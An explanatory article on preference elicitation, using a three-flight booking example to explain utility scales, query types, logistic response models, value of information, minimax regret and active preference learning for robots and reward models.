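# Asking people for their preferences: how systems choose questions, how wording shapes answers, and how far numeric answers can be trusted

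## Utilities, queries and what a numeric answer claims

Preference elicitation means asking people questions and using their answers to build a model of what they want. Economists, market researchers, clinicians and decision analysts have done this for decades with surveys and interviews. Software now does a good deal of it too, including recommender systems, trip planners, product configurators, and assistants that use a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to book or buy things for someone. Such a system works from an objective, which is a numerical description of a good result for the person it serves. Some of the numbers are missing, and the system asks questions to fill them in.

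A query is one question put to a person to reduce this uncertainty. The answer may be a choice between two options, a price, a probability, a mark out of ten or a few sentences of free text. The system computes with the answer, whatever its form. A price that a traveller gave after two seconds' thought goes into the same calculation as the fare in the airline's database, so it matters what the traveller meant by it and whether they would give the same figure tomorrow.

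### The number the system lacks

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set language models to work as booking assistants for simulated travellers. One of their examples offers three flights:

| Flight | Duration | Stops | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 h 15 min | 2 | $100 |
| 2 | 4 h 24 min | 0 | $750 |
| 3 | 7 h 13 min | 1 | $370 |

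No flight here beats another on every count. If we ignore stops, the choice is between time and money. Flight 3 costs $270 more than flight 1 and saves three hours and two minutes, or $89 per hour saved. Flight 2 costs a further $380 and saves another two hours and 49 minutes, or $135 per hour saved. A traveller who values an hour at less than $89 should take flight 1, one who values it at more than $135 should take flight 2, and anyone in between should take flight 3. The airline knows every duration and fare, but not how much this traveller values an hour.

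The system could guess. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without specific training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option, which here means flight 1 for everybody. The system could also watch what people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that people unintentionally reveal information about their preferences, for instance when they push a robot aside or switch it off. But the person may have to sit through some bad flights before the system learns what they prefer. Asking is quicker, though it still takes time and patience, and *Value of Information* (2026) has a flight assistant weigh that burden against the risk of acting on a guess.

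*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) observes that people find utility functions very hard to assess, but that a good decision usually requires only part of one. If an outcome cannot occur, its value does not affect the decision. In the example, the system only needs to learn whether the traveller values an hour at less than $89, between $89 and $135, or more than $135, because values within the same range, such as $95 and $120, lead to the same choice.

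### Utility and its scales

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The notation u(3) means the utility of flight 3. If a traveller likes flight 3 best, then flight 1, then flight 2, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 record that order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Both sets carry the same ordinal information, meaning the order of preference, but different cardinal information, meaning how much the traveller prefers one flight to another.

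The difference starts to matter when the traveller faces risk. We can assign a utility of 1 to the best journey one could assemble from the table (nonstop, 4 h 24 min, $100) and 0 to the worst (two stops, 10 h 15 min, $750). These endpoint outcomes fix the top and bottom of the scale. The traveller might then have to choose between flight 3 for certain and a standby ticket with an even chance of the best or the worst journey. The standby ticket has an expected utility of 0.5, so the traveller should choose flight 3 if u(3) is 0.9 and the standby ticket if u(3) is 0.2. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which option the traveller should choose.

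In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, the person chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axioms require that the person can compare any two options; that the comparisons never run in a circle; that no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else; and that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. One can add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing any decision, much as one can switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility of 0.6 therefore means nothing until someone names the endpoint outcomes, and it is not "twice as good" as 0.3, because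 moving the zero changes the ratio.

If a traveller could rank every possible combination of fare and duration, that ranking alone would show how much an hour is worth to them in dollars, because one could look for the combinations they ranked equally. But nobody ranks thousands of combinations. A system usually starts with two separate orderings, "shorter is better" and "cheaper is better". To trade time against money, it needs to know how much utility an hour takes away and how much a dollar takes away, on a common scale.

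The usual way to get a common scale is the additive model. As the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines it in its section *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, an additive utility is a sum of terms, one for each feature of the outcome:

u(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here each v runs from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best, and the weights w add up to 1. This form is common in current work on flight assistants. For example, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) treats a flight as four numbers and the traveller's taste as a set of weights on them, hidden from the assistant.

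Suppose the traveller's weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for duration and 0.2 for stops, and that each v is a straight line. Flight 1 has the best price and the worst duration and stops, so u(1) = 0.5. Flight 2 has the worst price and the best duration and stops, so u(2) is also 0.5. Flight 3 scores 0.585 on price, 0.519 on duration and 0.5 on stops, so u(3) = 0.5 × 0.585 + 0.3 × 0.519 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.548, and it wins narrowly. Anyone who states these weights also sets a price on time and stops, probably without noticing. An hour is worth 0.3/5.85 of a utility unit and a dollar 0.5/650, so this traveller would pay about $67 to save an hour and, by the same reasoning, $130 to avoid a stop.

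The model is simple because it assumes additive independence. Suppose one gamble gives a traveller an even chance of "cheap and nonstop" or "expensive with two stops", and another gives an even chance of "cheap with two stops" or "expensive and nonstop". Each attribute has the same chances in both gambles, so the additive model implies that the traveller is indifferent between them. A traveller who especially wants to avoid a flight that is both expensive and has two stops will prefer the second gamble, and no choice of weights can represent that preference. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use a less restrictive model that adds up functions of small groups of attributes, so that duration and stops, for example, can share a function. This model fits more people's preferences but requires more answers from them.

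### Kinds of query

The same traveller can face very different questions about the same flights. In the table below, "best" and "worst" are the endpoint outcomes from above.

| Query | Flight example | Constraint on the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value | If the best journey scores 1 and the worst 0, what does flight 3 score? | u(3) equals the score |
| Standard gamble | What chance of the best journey, with the worst otherwise, would be as good as flight 3 for certain? | u(3) equals that chance |
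| Bound | Would you take flight 3 over an even chance of the best or the worst? | Yes: u(3) is at least 0.5. No: at most 0.5 |
| Comparison | Flight 3 or flight 1? | u(3) ≥ u(1), or the reverse |
| Ranking | Put the three flights in order. | A chain, such as u(3) ≥ u(1) ≥ u(2) |
| Rating | How good is flight 3, from 1 to 10? | u(3) lies in whatever band the system assigns to that mark |
| Willingness to pay | Flight 1 costs $100. What is the most you would pay for the nonstop flight instead? | u(nonstop at that price) = u(1) |
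| Matching | What fare would make a one-stop flight two hours shorter than flight 3 exactly as good as flight 3? | The two utilities are equal |
| Open question | What matters to you on this trip? | None, until the system translates the words |

The direct question is the most efficient kind and the hardest to answer. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations* (2025) calls it a value query, which requests the utility number itself, and contrasts it with the comparison query, which requests only an order. Few people know their utilities as numbers, and the standard gamble is an attempt to tie the number to a choice they might actually make. The gamble yields the best outcome with chance p and the worst with chance 1 − p, so its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If the traveller is indifferent between the gamble and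 flight 3, then u(3) must equal p. For the traveller with the weights above, the right answer is 55 percent, but it is not obvious how anyone would arrive at 55 rather than 65 by introspection.

A bound query is a yes-or-no question about whether a value is above a stated figure, so the person doesn't have to produce a number. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) describes bound queries as easier to answer and more plausible as a mental task, and notes that in principle they can reach any precision. Each question halves the remaining range. If u(3) is above 0.5, the next question asks about 0.75, and if it is below that, the next asks about 0.625. Five answers narrow the range to a width of 1/32, and seven to less than 0.01. This assumes that every answer is correct, including later ones, such as whether the traveller prefers flight 3 to a gamble with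 54.7 percent odds.

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person says they would buy something, so the question is about money rather than chances. Matching asks the person to fill in a missing number, which may be a fare, a duration or any other quantity, so that two options become equally good. The example traveller should answer $750 to the pricing question in the table and about $503 to the matching question, since two hours at about $67 an hour add $133 to $370. Both answers are equalities, and an equality leaves only a thin slice of the space of possible weights, which is why numeric answers look so efficient in theory.

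A comparison is weaker, but less so than one might expect. Jeon and colleagues describe each comparison, for a linear utility function, as a plane that cuts the space of possible functions in two, with the answer ruling out one side. Suppose the traveller picks flight 3 from the three on offer. Under the additive model with straight lines, flight 3 beats flight 1 only if the weight on price is below about 0.55, and it beats flight 2 only if that weight is above about 0.45, so this single choice narrows the weight to about a tenth of the scale. It reveals almost nothing about how the remaining weight divides between duration and stops, because those two rise and fall together in these flights. Learning that would take a different set of flights.

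Qiu and colleagues show how quickly an assistant can learn preferences from such choices. Their ideal assistant started with 624 possible travellers, all equally likely. In each round it saw one choice among three flights and updated by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. It predicted the right flight in new sets 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five, compared with 33 percent by chance. The travellers were simulated and never contradicted themselves, so these figures are probably an upper limit for real people.

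A ranking of n flights gives n − 1 inequalities between neighbours, which imply the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods for training AI systems on people's judgements, counts binary comparisons and rankings among the most common types of feedback in that field. Some designs also accept "no preference". In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), "I prefer a" means that u(a) − u(b) is above a small negative allowance for error. "Indifferent" means that the two utilities differ by no more than the size of that allowance, so this answer also gives quite a lot of information.

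The reply to an open question may be the richest kind of answer, but it has no mathematical form. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) gives an example for a weekend trip: no Friday departure before 12:30 p.m., no ticket above $400, and, within those limits, a strong preference for direct flights and for leaving after 3:30 p.m. The system can apply the limits by deleting every flight that breaks them, but "strongly preferred" is harder to translate because the traveller hasn't said how much more they would pay. Jeon and colleagues interpret language with a "grounding function", a rule that maps a sentence to the behaviours that would satisfy it. They then treat the speaker as having chosen this sentence over the others available. This approach depends on the system having the right list of alternative sentences, and they acknowledge that this unspoken list may be wrong.

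Every type of query in the table can concern a whole outcome or a single attribute. "With fare and duration the same, how much worse are two stops than one?" concerns one attribute, while "flight 3 or flight 1?" compares whole outcomes. The assistant in *Value of Information* asks a multiple-choice question about one aspect of the traveller's preference. Single-attribute questions are easier to hold in mind, but they determine only the shape of each v, such as the curve for stops or the curve for duration, and not the weights between them. To find the weights, the system must also ask the traveller a question in which two attributes change together.

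### The logistic response model

So far this section has treated each answer as a fact about the utility function. But people make mistakes, get bored and change their minds, and a system that ignores this can make serious errors. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026) assumes that people reply without error and that their replies are recorded correctly. Under that assumption, every reply permanently rules out some utility functions, so a single mistaken reply rules out the true one.

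The alternative is a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the person's utility function. The commonest for choices is logistic:

P(a over b) = exp(βu(a)) / [exp(βu(a)) + exp(βu(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(a) − u(b)]))

Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The probability of choosing a depends only on the difference u(a) − u(b). It is one half when the utilities are equal and approaches one as the difference grows. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit the model approaches the error-free one. Economists reach the same formula by adding Gumbel-distributed random noise to each utility. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed distance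 of the best one. The formula remains the default. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), for example, a film recommender keeps a probability distribution over eight weights and uses the formula to update it from pairwise answers.

Suppose β is 10 for the traveller with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flight 3 leads flight 1 by 0.048, so the traveller picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.48)), or 62 percent. The best journey leads flight 1 by 0.5, so the traveller picks it over flight 1 with probability 99.3 percent. Now suppose the system assigns equal probability to this traveller and a more frugal one, whose weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The frugal traveller would pick flight 3 over flight 1 only 9 percent of the time. If the person picks flight 3, the probability that the first description is right rises from 50 percent to 0.62/(0.62 + 0.09), about 87 percent. If the person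 picks flight 1, it falls to about 30 percent. A model that assumes error-free choices would move it to 100 percent in the first case and 0 in the second. With the first traveller, such a model would wrongly rule out the correct description 38 percent of the time.

This model extracts cardinal information from ordinal replies, which is slightly odd. It treats hesitation as a measure of distance, so a 62–38 split means a small gap and a 99–1 split a large one. That is reasonable when people waver because two options are close, but less so when they waver because they are tired or because one of the flights has a confusing description. β always appears multiplied by the utilities, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. The system has to fix either β or the scale of the utilities by assumption.

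### Unit, zero and range

A number in a reply is useful only if the system interprets its unit, zero and range as the person intended. Careful drafting solves only part of this problem. If a traveller offers $60 to avoid a delay, the system must establish whether that is $60 an hour or $60 for the whole delay, and whether it covers the traveller alone or a family of four. A zero for flight 1 may mean "worst of these three" or "I would rather stay at home", and a system that also decides whether to book anything must distinguish the two.

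The meaning of a weight also depends on the range of prices, which is a subtler problem. Suppose the traveller says that price matters as much as duration and stops put together, and the system enters a price weight of 0.5. If fares run from $100 to $750, this weight implies that an hour of the traveller's time is worth $67, as before. If a single $1,400 fare then appears in the search results and the system stretches its price scale to include it, the same weight implies $133 an hour, although the traveller's preferences have not changed.

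*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) sets starting values for the coefficients of a choice model by having a language model estimate what a traveller of a given description would want. Since, in the paper's words, "utility coefficients have no natural units", there is little point in asking for one directly. The system instead asks for a quantity that has meaning outside the model, the number of Swiss francs this traveller would pay to save an hour. It divides the answer by 60 to get francs per minute and multiplies by the utility of one franc, with a minus sign because longer journeys are worse. To compare the ordinary train with Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed maglev, it asks how many extra francs the traveller would pay for the train if time and cost were identical, which makes Swissmetro the zero point. On seven datasets of people's choices, starting values obtained this way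 predicted first choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than a starting point with no information.

That is decent evidence that the conversion works, though the numbers all came from a language model, which might interpret "francs per hour" more uniformly than a thousand travellers would. Even with a clear unit, the plausible ranges that Arcanjo and colleagues requested for each quantity were too narrow, and they had to widen them about sixteenfold before the system could learn properly from later choices. Where a task has no price, they fall back on a scale from −100 to 100 relative to a baseline level, and the designers choose how much utility 100 stands for.

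Ratings have this difficulty all the time. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) train AI agents on six types of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons. They fit the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and the ratings by squared error, which treats each rating as a measured quantity. Their raters are programs that divide the range of true scores into ten equal bands, so the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. People who keep 10 for perfection, or never go below 6 out of politeness, use a different scale. The good results the paper reports for some kinds of feedback therefore can't show how squared error handles these people's ratings.

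### Three tests of reliability

Nobody can observe a person's true utility, so we can't use it to check whether a stated number is reliable enough for how a system uses it. We can instead check answers against each other in three ways.

The simplest test is to ask the same person the same question again, after they have had time to forget their reply. The response model predicts some disagreement even when the person's utility function is perfectly stable. The traveller who picks flight 3 over flight 1 with probability 0.62 will give the same answer on two independent occasions only 53 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). A reversal between the best journey and flight 1 would be far more worrying. Passing the test shows little by itself, because a person who answers "$50" to every question about money, just because it is a comfortable number, would also pass.

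A person's answers are internally consistent if they can all be true together. If the traveller firmly prefers flight 3 to flight 1, flight 1 to flight 2 and flight 2 to flight 3, no utility function fits. Numeric answers allow finer checks. A traveller who would pay $67 to save one hour should, under straight-line utilities, pay about $133 to save two. If they say $67 again, they may not have been attending to the number of hours. Or the second hour may really be worth less to them, in which case the straight-line assumption is wrong. An inconsistency shows that the answers do not fit the model, but further questions are needed to learn which of the two to correct.

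Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. The matching question earlier produced a fare of $503 for a flight two hours shorter than flight 3, so the traveller should choose that shorter flight at $460 over flight 3 at $370. A single refusal is weak evidence against invariance, because at β = 10 the model predicts acceptance only 58 percent of the time. But if most people who name fares around $503 then refuse $460, the two procedures disagree systematically. Experiments comparing stated prices with choices have found such disagreements many times. Averaging repeated answers removes random error, but the matching question and the choice will still imply different prices for an hour saved. The polyhedral method also assumes that a single true utility function underlies the answers, which gives the system no way to decide which price to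 use.

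## Choosing which question to ask next

People answer only a few questions before they lose patience, so a system should ask the ones most likely to improve its decision. It needs to track what is still uncertain about the person's utility function and use that to score each possible question.

Some systems keep a probability distribution over a list of possible utility functions. They start with a prior, the probability of each function before any question, and update it by Bayes' rule after every answer. The assistant that began with 624 possible travellers worked this way. Other systems keep only the set of utility functions consistent with every answer so far, without probabilities. A set needs no prior and is quick to update, but unlike a probability distribution, it doesn't allow for mistaken answers. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation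 under Noisy Preference Models*, point out that updating a distribution is often too slow for real-time use.

### What one question is worth

This example uses the same three flights, ignores stops, and assumes that 60 percent of travellers on this route are patient and value an hour at $70, while the other 40 percent are hurried and value it at $143. Flight 2 saves 5 h 51 min over flight 1 and costs $650 more, so a hurried traveller gains 5.85 × 143 − 650, or $187, by taking it. The other entries below use the same calculation, always relative to flight 1.

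| | Patient traveller | Hurried traveller | Average (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Flight 2 | −$241 | $187 | −$69.80 |
| Flight 3 | −$58 | $164 | $30.80 |

If the system asks nothing, it should book flight 3, which gives an average gain of $30.80. Flight 3 is not a terrible choice for either kind of traveller, though each has a better option.

Suppose the system asks a bound query, "Would you pay $100 to save an hour?" If everyone answers correctly, hurried travellers say yes and patient ones say no. After a yes, the probability that the traveller is hurried rises from 0.4 to 1, and the system books flight 2 for a gain of $187. After a no, it books flight 1 for a gain of zero. The average gain is now 0.4 × $187 = $74.80, so the question is worth $74.80 − $30.80 = $44.

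This figure is the expected value of information. For a query q with possible answers r and possible decisions x, the formula is

EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · maxₓ EU(x | r) − maxₓ EU(x)

where EU(x | r) is the expected utility of decision x after the system has updated on answer r. The sum is the average result of deciding after the answer, and the last term is the result of deciding now. A question can only have value if at least one of its answers would change the decision. "Do you prefer a window seat?" may reveal a lot about a traveller, but it is worth nothing here if every flight has free window seats. The formula also provides a stopping rule: the system should stop asking when the best remaining question is worth less than the time and annoyance it causes.

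### What happens when some answers are wrong

People misread questions and click the wrong button. Suppose a random 20 percent of answers are reversed. Of all travellers, 32 percent are now hurried and say yes (0.4 × 0.8), and 12 percent are patient and say yes (0.6 × 0.2). A traveller who says yes is therefore 73 percent likely to be hurried (0.32/0.44). At those odds, the expected gain is $70 from flight 2 and $103 from flight 3, so the system books flight 3 after a yes, as it would have done without asking.

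A no is more useful. After a no, the probability that the traveller is patient is 0.48/0.56, or 86 percent. Flight 3 then has an expected loss of $26.29, so the system switches to flight 1. Since 56 percent of travellers say no, avoiding that loss is worth 0.56 × $26.29, or $14.72, on average. An error rate of 20 percent therefore reduces the value of the question from $44 to about $15.

A system that assumed every answer was correct would miss this. It would still compute $44, and it would ask the question even if being asked bothered the traveller as much as losing $20. It would also book flight 2 after every yes, although 27 percent of yeses come from patient travellers, who each end up $241 worse off than on flight 1. Its average gain would be 0.32 × 187 − 0.12 × 241, or $30.92, which is 12 cents more than if it had never asked.

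A system can estimate the error rate with the repeat test described earlier. If errors are independent and happen 20 percent of the time, two answers to the same question will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If people tend to repeat their mistakes, the test will underestimate the error rate.

### Maximum regret

The 60–40 split might come from past bookings, or it might be a guess. A system that keeps only a set of possible utility functions doesn't need it. For each flight it computes the regret under each function, meaning how far the flight falls short of the best one. If U is the set of functions still considered possible, the maximum regret of decision x is

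MR(x, U) = max over u in U of [maxᵧ u(y) − u(x)]

and the minimax-regret decision is the one with the smallest maximum.

| | Regret if patient | Regret if hurried | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | $0 | $187 | $187 |
| Flight 2 | $241 | $0 | $241 |
| Flight 3 | $58 | $23 | $58 |

The system again books flight 3, now with a guarantee that it is within $58 of the best choice whichever kind of traveller this is. The two methods agree here, but they would differ if 90 percent of travellers were patient. The Bayesian system would then book flight 1, while minimax regret would still recommend flight 3 because it ignores how rare hurried travellers are. That caution is sensible only when nobody knows the proportions.

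A system can also use minimax regret to choose questions. For each question, it calculates the smallest maximum regret it could guarantee after each possible answer, then asks the question whose worst answer leaves the lowest maximum regret. If replies are error-free, the $100 question reduces maximum regret from $58 to zero whichever answer the person gives.

Another cautious rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst case. In the payoff table, it picks flight 1, whose gain is zero for everyone. If we measure gains from flight 2 instead, flight 2's gains are all zero and maximin picks flight 2. Its choice therefore depends on where each utility function has its zero, which the person never told us. Regret doesn't depend on the zero because it is a difference between two utilities from the same function.

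*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two rules, maximin and minimax regret, on larger problems. A Markov decision process models a task in which an agent acts repeatedly and each action affects the situation it faces next. Here the rewards are unknown. Maximin was much faster to compute because it requires only two linear programs, but the plans chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best plan under the true rewards.

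### Halving the possibilities

One approach is to ignore the decision the answers will inform and learn as much about the person as possible. If each comparison cuts the remaining space of possible weights near its middle, either answer removes about half the volume, and ten answers leave about a thousandth of it. Market researchers have used such techniques, known as polyhedral methods, since the early 2000s.

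Halving that volume can lead a system to ask questions that don't affect the current choice. Once the traveller has picked flight 3 from the three on offer, the largest remaining uncertainty is how they weigh duration against stops. A volume-halving system would ask about that next, even though the flight is already chosen. The answer could be useful for later trips, so the method makes more sense for an assistant that will book travel for years than for one that will make a single booking.

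*Regret-based Reward Elicitation* tested this difference. With one strategy, "halve largest gap", the system asked about the midpoint of the widest remaining reward range. With another, "current solution", it focused on rewards that affected the plan under consideration. Halving the largest gap reduced regret more slowly, but the system had to compute minimax regret only when deciding whether to stop, and it could make that check every few answers instead of after each one.

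### Looking more than one question ahead

The value of information, as computed above, assumes that the system will decide immediately after the next answer, which can make the system stop asking too soon. Suppose the error rate in the flight example is 35 percent. A "no" then makes the traveller 73.6 percent likely to be patient, just below the 73.9 percent needed for flight 1 to be a better choice than flight 3. A "yes" doesn't make flight 2 the best choice either. Since neither answer changes the booking, the question has zero value, and a system that looks only one step ahead won't ask it.

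But two such questions, with independent errors, are worth asking. If the traveller answers no to both, they are 84 percent likely to be patient, and the system switches to flight 1. Being able to switch is worth $6.67 on average. The system only needs to ask the second question if the first answer is no, so it asks about one and a half questions per traveller. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as each question costs less than about $4.

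*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as a single decision problem of this kind. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the true state and has to infer it. In elicitation the hidden state is the person's utility function, the observations are the answers, and the actions are the possible questions plus the possible final decisions. If b is the system's current probability distribution, bᵣ is the distribution after answer r, and c is the cost of a question, the value of being in position b is

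V(b) = max { maxₓ EU(x | b), max_q [ Σᵣ P(r | b, q) · V(bᵣ) − c ] }

The left-hand option is to decide now, and the right-hand option is to ask the best question and then continue optimally, so V appears on both sides of the equation. One-step selection replaces the inner V with the utility of deciding as soon as that question is answered.

The exact solution is usually infeasible to compute because the number of possible conversations grows so fast with each question. With 100 yes-or-no questions, looking two questions ahead means checking 40,000 combinations of questions and answers, and looking three ahead means eight million. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, note that most published methods look only one step ahead. They tried looking further ahead with two kinds of search. Exhaustive search gave better recommendations, but beyond a single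 step it was feasible only on their smallest problem, a film recommender with 18 possible questions. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences of questions instead of checking them all, scaled better but gave somewhat worse recommendations.

Martin and colleagues' main proposal is to drop the explicit model of the person. A Bayesian system has to maintain a distribution over utility functions, and even with standard simplifying assumptions it can only approximate the update after each answer. They instead train a neural network on records of past sessions. Given the questions and answers so far, the network predicts how the user would answer a new question and how satisfied the user would be with the item the recommender would suggest. Calculating the value of information requires only these two quantities, so the system can score a question without an explicit utility function.

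The tests used simulated users built from film ratings and Amazon music reviews. The system asked each user up to ten questions, such as whether they liked a certain genre, and the user had a 10 percent chance of quitting after each one. The model-free versions recommended items at least as good as those the Bayesian versions recommended, and were usually faster.

The result is promising, but the simulation's conditions favored the method. The training sessions used randomly chosen questions, so every question appeared often. A company whose assistant always opens with the same three questions would have little data about the others. The network that predicted best also ignored the order of the answers. This works for simulated users, whose replies do not depend on order, but may not work for real ones.

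### Asking about side effects and costs

In the flight example, the system knows every factor that might matter and lacks only the weights. But a household robot's owner may have said nothing about most of the things the robot could damage. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a robot told to turn off a switch in a house where doors, boxes and a carpet lie along the possible routes. The owner has not said whether the robot may dirty the carpet or move the boxes.

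The robot could make only the changes that the owner has explicitly permitted, which is safe but may mean a long detour. Zhang and colleagues keep this as the default and let the robot ask whether certain side effects are acceptable, choosing the query by minimax regret. Suppose the route across the carpet takes 10 steps, the one that moves a box takes 14, and the one that disturbs nothing takes 30, and the robot may ask about only one thing. If it asks about the carpet and the owner says no, it has to walk 30 steps when the owner might have let it move the box, so its regret could be 16. If it asks about the box and the owner says no, the owner might still have allowed the carpet, so its regret could be 20. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet, because the worst-case regret is smaller. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the owner is to mind, and it never asks about objects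 that no useful route would disturb.

According to *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a short version of the same work, the algorithm was much faster than a more exhaustive search and found much better queries than the best existing heuristic. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) then considered the case where the robot has no plan it knows to be safe. The robot must keep asking until it finds one or can prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average. The proof requires enough refusals to block every route. If every route either crosses the carpet or moves a box, two refusals are enough, however many other objects are in the house.

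This work treats a side effect as either allowed or forbidden. In practice the owner may accept a little dirt if avoiding it would take the robot an hour, so the robot again needs to learn weights. In the 2010s roboticists developed methods for this, called active reward learning. The robot shows a person two short movements, the person picks the better one, and the robot updates its weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles.

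Some of these systems chose the pair of movements whose answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. With a logistic response model, this rule gives the best possible score to a question comparing two identical movements, although the robot learns nothing from the answer. Every utility function predicts a 50–50 answer, so either answer halves the probability of every function before rescaling, and the rule counts this as removing half the space. The same question scores zero on mutual information, which measures how much an answer is expected to change the distribution after rescaling.

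### Recent results on choosing comparisons

Companies that train chatbots face this problem on a much larger scale. They pay people to compare pairs of responses, then fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to the results. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how to find the preferred response in every pair in a collection with as few human judgements as possible. They assume the logistic response model and treat the difference in reward between two responses as a weighted sum of features.

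Many earlier methods borrowed their criteria from the classical design of experiments. They choose questions to shrink the widest confidence intervals around the estimated differences, or the overall volume of uncertainty. Zhao and Jun object that the width of an interval matters less than whether it includes zero. Suppose one difference is estimated at 1.2, give or take 0.8, and another at 0.1, give or take 0.2. The first interval is four times as wide, but all of it lies above zero, so it is already clear which response people prefer. The second runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so people could prefer either response.

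Their greedy rule scores each pair by its margin of error minus the absolute value of its estimate, and picks the pair with the highest score. Here the scores are −0.4 and 0.1, so the system asks about the pair with the narrow interval. They analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where one is a near-tie with a reward difference of ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A method that uses only interval widths needs on the order of d/ε² judgements, because it keeps asking about every pair until the near-tie is resolved. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a near-tie of 0.1, that is 10,000 judgements against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

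They also prove a lower bound on the number of judgements that any reliable method needs, and design a more elaborate algorithm that comes close to it. The gap depends on the strongest preference in the collection. If that preference has a probability of 95 percent, the main term in the algorithm's guarantee is at most about three times the corresponding term in the lower bound. At 99.3 percent, it is at most about 19 times that term.

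On a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, the greedy rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives, including random selection. Zhao and Jun then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. The results again favoured the greedy rule, although some confidence intervals included zero.

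This rule may not suit a booking assistant. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as an equal failure, so the greedy rule spends about half of its 200 judgements on the near-tie. For someone choosing a flight, getting a near-tie wrong does the least harm, because the two options are almost equally good. The expected value of information would be low for that question, so a system that used that measure would leave it unanswered. The guarantees also assume that a fixed set of weights and the logistic formula correctly describe people's answers.

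### The objection from unstable preferences

Active learning methods choose each question based on earlier answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that these methods assume stable preferences, a model that can represent those preferences, and limited noise, and that moral judgements may violate all three assumptions. Their main example is choosing which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, based on facts such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents.

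They cite a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues in which participants made 60 such choices a day for ten days. The weight that many participants gave to the patients' features varied considerably from day to day. On some repeated comparisons, people departed from their own majority answer 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. That is not far from the 20 percent error rate that removed two-thirds of the question's value in the flight example.

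To see how this affects question selection, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who weighed 3 to 15 features and asked each one up to 50 comparison questions. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. A Bayesian method chose the question with the highest mutual information, and a "version-space" method chose the comparison whose two options its current best model scored most nearly equal. They then measured how well the learned weights predicted 1,000 new choices.

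In one set of simulations, people changed their weights partway through. Some started to care about only one feature, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods always beat random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. For example, when people dropped all but their most important feature after ten comparisons, it was ahead of random questions again within another ten. But with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to refine estimates of weights that people no longer held, and the old answers still influenced which questions they chose next.

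Active learning usually helped little when the system had the wrong model of how people decide. The system fitted a weighted sum of features. When the simulated people instead used if-then rules or considered facts that the system didn't know about, all the methods became less accurate and the gap between them shrank. The active methods were still more accurate than the others when there were a few interactions between features, such as dependents counting for more when the patient is young.

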